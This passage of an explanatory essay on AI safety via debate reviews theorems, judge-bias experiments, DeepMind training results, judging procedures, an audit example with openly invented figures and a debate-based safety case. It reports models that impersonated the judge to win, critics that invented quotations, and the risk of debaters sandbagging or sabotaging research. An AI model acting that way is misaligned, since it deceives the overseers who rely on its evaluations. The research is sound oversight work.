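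Even for stable arguments, the theorem shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof's method for constructing that strategy requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the strategy another way. The proof's upper bound on Bob's effort also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. (An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.) In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with this protocol on long texts with verifiable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still found that the incentives were misaligned.

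None of these theorems shows how to correct a judge who makes the same mistake every time. Random errors average out over many judgements, but a consistent bias doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### When debaters train against the judge

A steady bias matters more once developers reward debaters for winning, because the debaters learn whatever persuades the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much a debater could gain by exploiting a judge's biases. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. The rewritten side was right in only some of the debates.

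Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one of six model judges' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the other, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect. But training selects in a similar way, because it reinforces the speeches that win.

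Defenders of debate reply that the opponent trains too, and can learn to expose tricks. The best test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both debaters on competition-style maths problems. "Alice" wrote a solution, "Bob" criticised it, and a smaller model that stayed fixed during training decided whether Alice's answer was right. In the comparison group, Alice trained without a critic.

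Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and largely stayed there, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and the peak without one. Keeping accuracy from falling may matter more than the two-point gain in the peak, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

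The defenders' reply is therefore partly right, but the critic, Bob, learned tricks as well. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. In most runs Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it scored higher whenever the judge ruled against Alice, and by late in training it rarely conceded. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution.

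In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob, the critic, for telling the truth, and Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Bob made slow progress when the reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The critic could therefore meet the second assumption while the judge failed the third.

It is less clear how much the critic's own training contributes. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, critics that didn't train were no better than having no critic. But the team also cites Gould and colleagues, who improved the critic by picking the best of several drafts instead of training it, and found that this added little. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an earlier paper by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues, reports more encouraging results from training both sides. The initial model won 31% of debates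 against other versions and the fully trained one won 67%, while the judge became more accurate.

A trained opponent can probably neutralise some biases better than others. If judges prefer long speeches, both sides can write them, and the advantage cancels out. But a preference for comforting answers helps only the side defending such an answer, and the opponent can point out the bias but can't use it. Training both debaters equally well won't remove this second kind of advantage, so developers need to look for it in the judge before training starts.

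### Choosing a procedure

A developer who uses critics has to decide when the judge hears them. Appeals after the verdict take less work, because only disputed cases need a second look, and the critic can attack the judge's stated reasons. But they add the pressure of an objection, which made the models in Kim and Khashabi's study give up more right answers than when they compared the same arguments side by side. A reasonable compromise is to send appeals to a judge who hasn't ruled and doesn't know the first verdict. This takes more work per appeal and discards whatever the first judge learned from the case, but the extra work is usually small with a language model.

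For most tasks studied so far, one critique gives most of the benefit. Extra rounds are worthwhile when they narrow a dispute, as in the example of the program running the wrong version of outside code. They may also help weak judges, as Alice's final reply did in the DeepMind experiment, apparently by making the judge look at the mathematics more closely. But the normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn, and Alice's replies became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations against Bob. A sensible default is one critique, with a reply only if it addresses a specific point that the judge can check.

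The choice between arguments and evidence depends on what the judge can verify. In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a third, the judge, which had to identify the digit. The first program tried to lead the judge to the right answer, while the second chose a wrong answer in advance and tried to lead the judge to that. After six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. The second program could reveal misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. Similarly, software that checked quotations would have stopped Bob from inventing them.

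Evidence alone may not be enough, because a judge who sees a program fail a test still has to know whether the test was fair and whether the failure matters. An argument can explain this. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that, if necessary, judges could decide only the debates in which one side gives positive proof. This protects against confident lies but leaves many questions unanswered. Irving and colleagues would reward debaters for admitting ignorance, provided they can show that the question is too hard to settle. Without that condition, a debater could win every time by saying that nobody can know.

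Irving and colleagues also suggest using several judges and taking a majority vote. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because the question triggers a common bias, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Voting makes no difference if the judges all make the same mistakes.

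Discussion among judges can make shared mistakes worse. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven model judges and instructed some of them to start with a false belief about the topic. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58% to 64%, but about half of that gain only recovered accuracy lost during the preceding debate. Separate votes from different kinds of judges therefore look safer than a discussion among copies.

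Judges' confidence can also help developers decide which answers to rely on. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who judged debates were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. But they were that confident in only 28% of their answers, so a developer who relied on those alone would need another way to settle the remaining questions.

### An audit on 200 cases

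A developer can test rebuttals on cases with known answers before allowing them. Suppose a company uses a model judge to approve or reject code written by an AI system. Auditors take a random sample of 200 past programs, of which 60 were faulty and 140 sound. On its own, the judge wrongly approves 20 faulty programs and wrongly rejects 10 sound ones. It is right in 170 cases, so $a$ is 85%.

The auditors then have a critic argue against every verdict and try two procedures. In the appeal procedure, the critic's objection goes to the judge that has just ruled. In the fresh-judge procedure, another copy of the judge reads the program and the critique without seeing the first verdict, and the critic has to include a test that the judge can run. These are the invented results:

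| | Appeal to the same judge | Fresh judge with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts lost ($h$) | 20 of 170 (11.8%) | 5 of 170 (2.9%) |
| Wrong verdicts corrected ($c$) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| New accuracy | 84% | 90% |
| Change in accuracy, with margin of error | −1 point (−7 to +5) | +5 points (+1 to +9) |

For the fresh judge, the accuracy formula gives

$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.029) + 0.15 \times 0.50 \approx 0.90$$

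The auditors also ask a fresh judge to rule without seeing a critique. This judge reverses four right verdicts and corrects three wrong ones, so a second ruling alone doesn't explain the gain. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the company should send critiques to a fresh judge and refuse appeals to the same judge, even though those appeals correct more errors.

But approving a faulty program may do much more harm than rejecting a sound one. Suppose the remaining mistakes break down like this:

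| | Faulty programs approved | Sound programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20 | 10 |
| Appeal to the same judge | 6 | 26 |
| Fresh judge with a test | 9 | 11 |

The appeal procedure approves three fewer faulty programs than the fresh judge but rejects 15 more sound ones. It is therefore the better choice if one wrong approval does more harm than five wrong rejections. The company should decide how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong rejection before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick a ratio to suit a favourite procedure.

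The decision also depends on the mix of cases. At the measured rates, the fresh-judge procedure stops helping once the judge's accuracy without it reaches about 94%. The company should therefore repeat the audit if it later sends the judge mostly easy programs. It should also do so whenever it retrains the critic, because $h$ and $c$ are specific to each pair of critic and judge. A critic trained to win against this judge could have a much higher $h$ than the one the auditors tested.

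### What a safety case based on debate still lacks

An audit can support one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. The hypothetical system in the paper does AI research inside a company, and the main danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

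One copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate, so that neither side could do much better by changing its strategy.
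2. A system that plays debate this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors without serious harm.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Developers still need a way to show that a model isn't holding back during training. A debater might avoid a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it, which would violate the assumption that critics report what they find. One proposed check is to keep training the critic against a fixed opponent and see whether the opponent's score falls. If it doesn't, the opponent probably wasn't hiding a better strategy.

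The sketch also assumes that human judges reward the right answers often enough, and that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments. It relies on the prover-estimator protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, so the sketch is useful only if most relevant questions have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions about values, partly because they expect people to have fewer consistent biases on technical questions. The experiments with jargon and long speeches suggest that developers would have to test this expectation too.

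*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers mostly use one to justify a system they have already built. Buhl and colleagues partly avoid this criticism by continuing to train the system while it is in use. But they still need to explain how a wrong answer could lead to harm, because their argument limits how often the system errs, not how bad each error is. An error rate of 1% might be acceptable for a thousand research suggestions that people will test later, but not for one irreversible decision.
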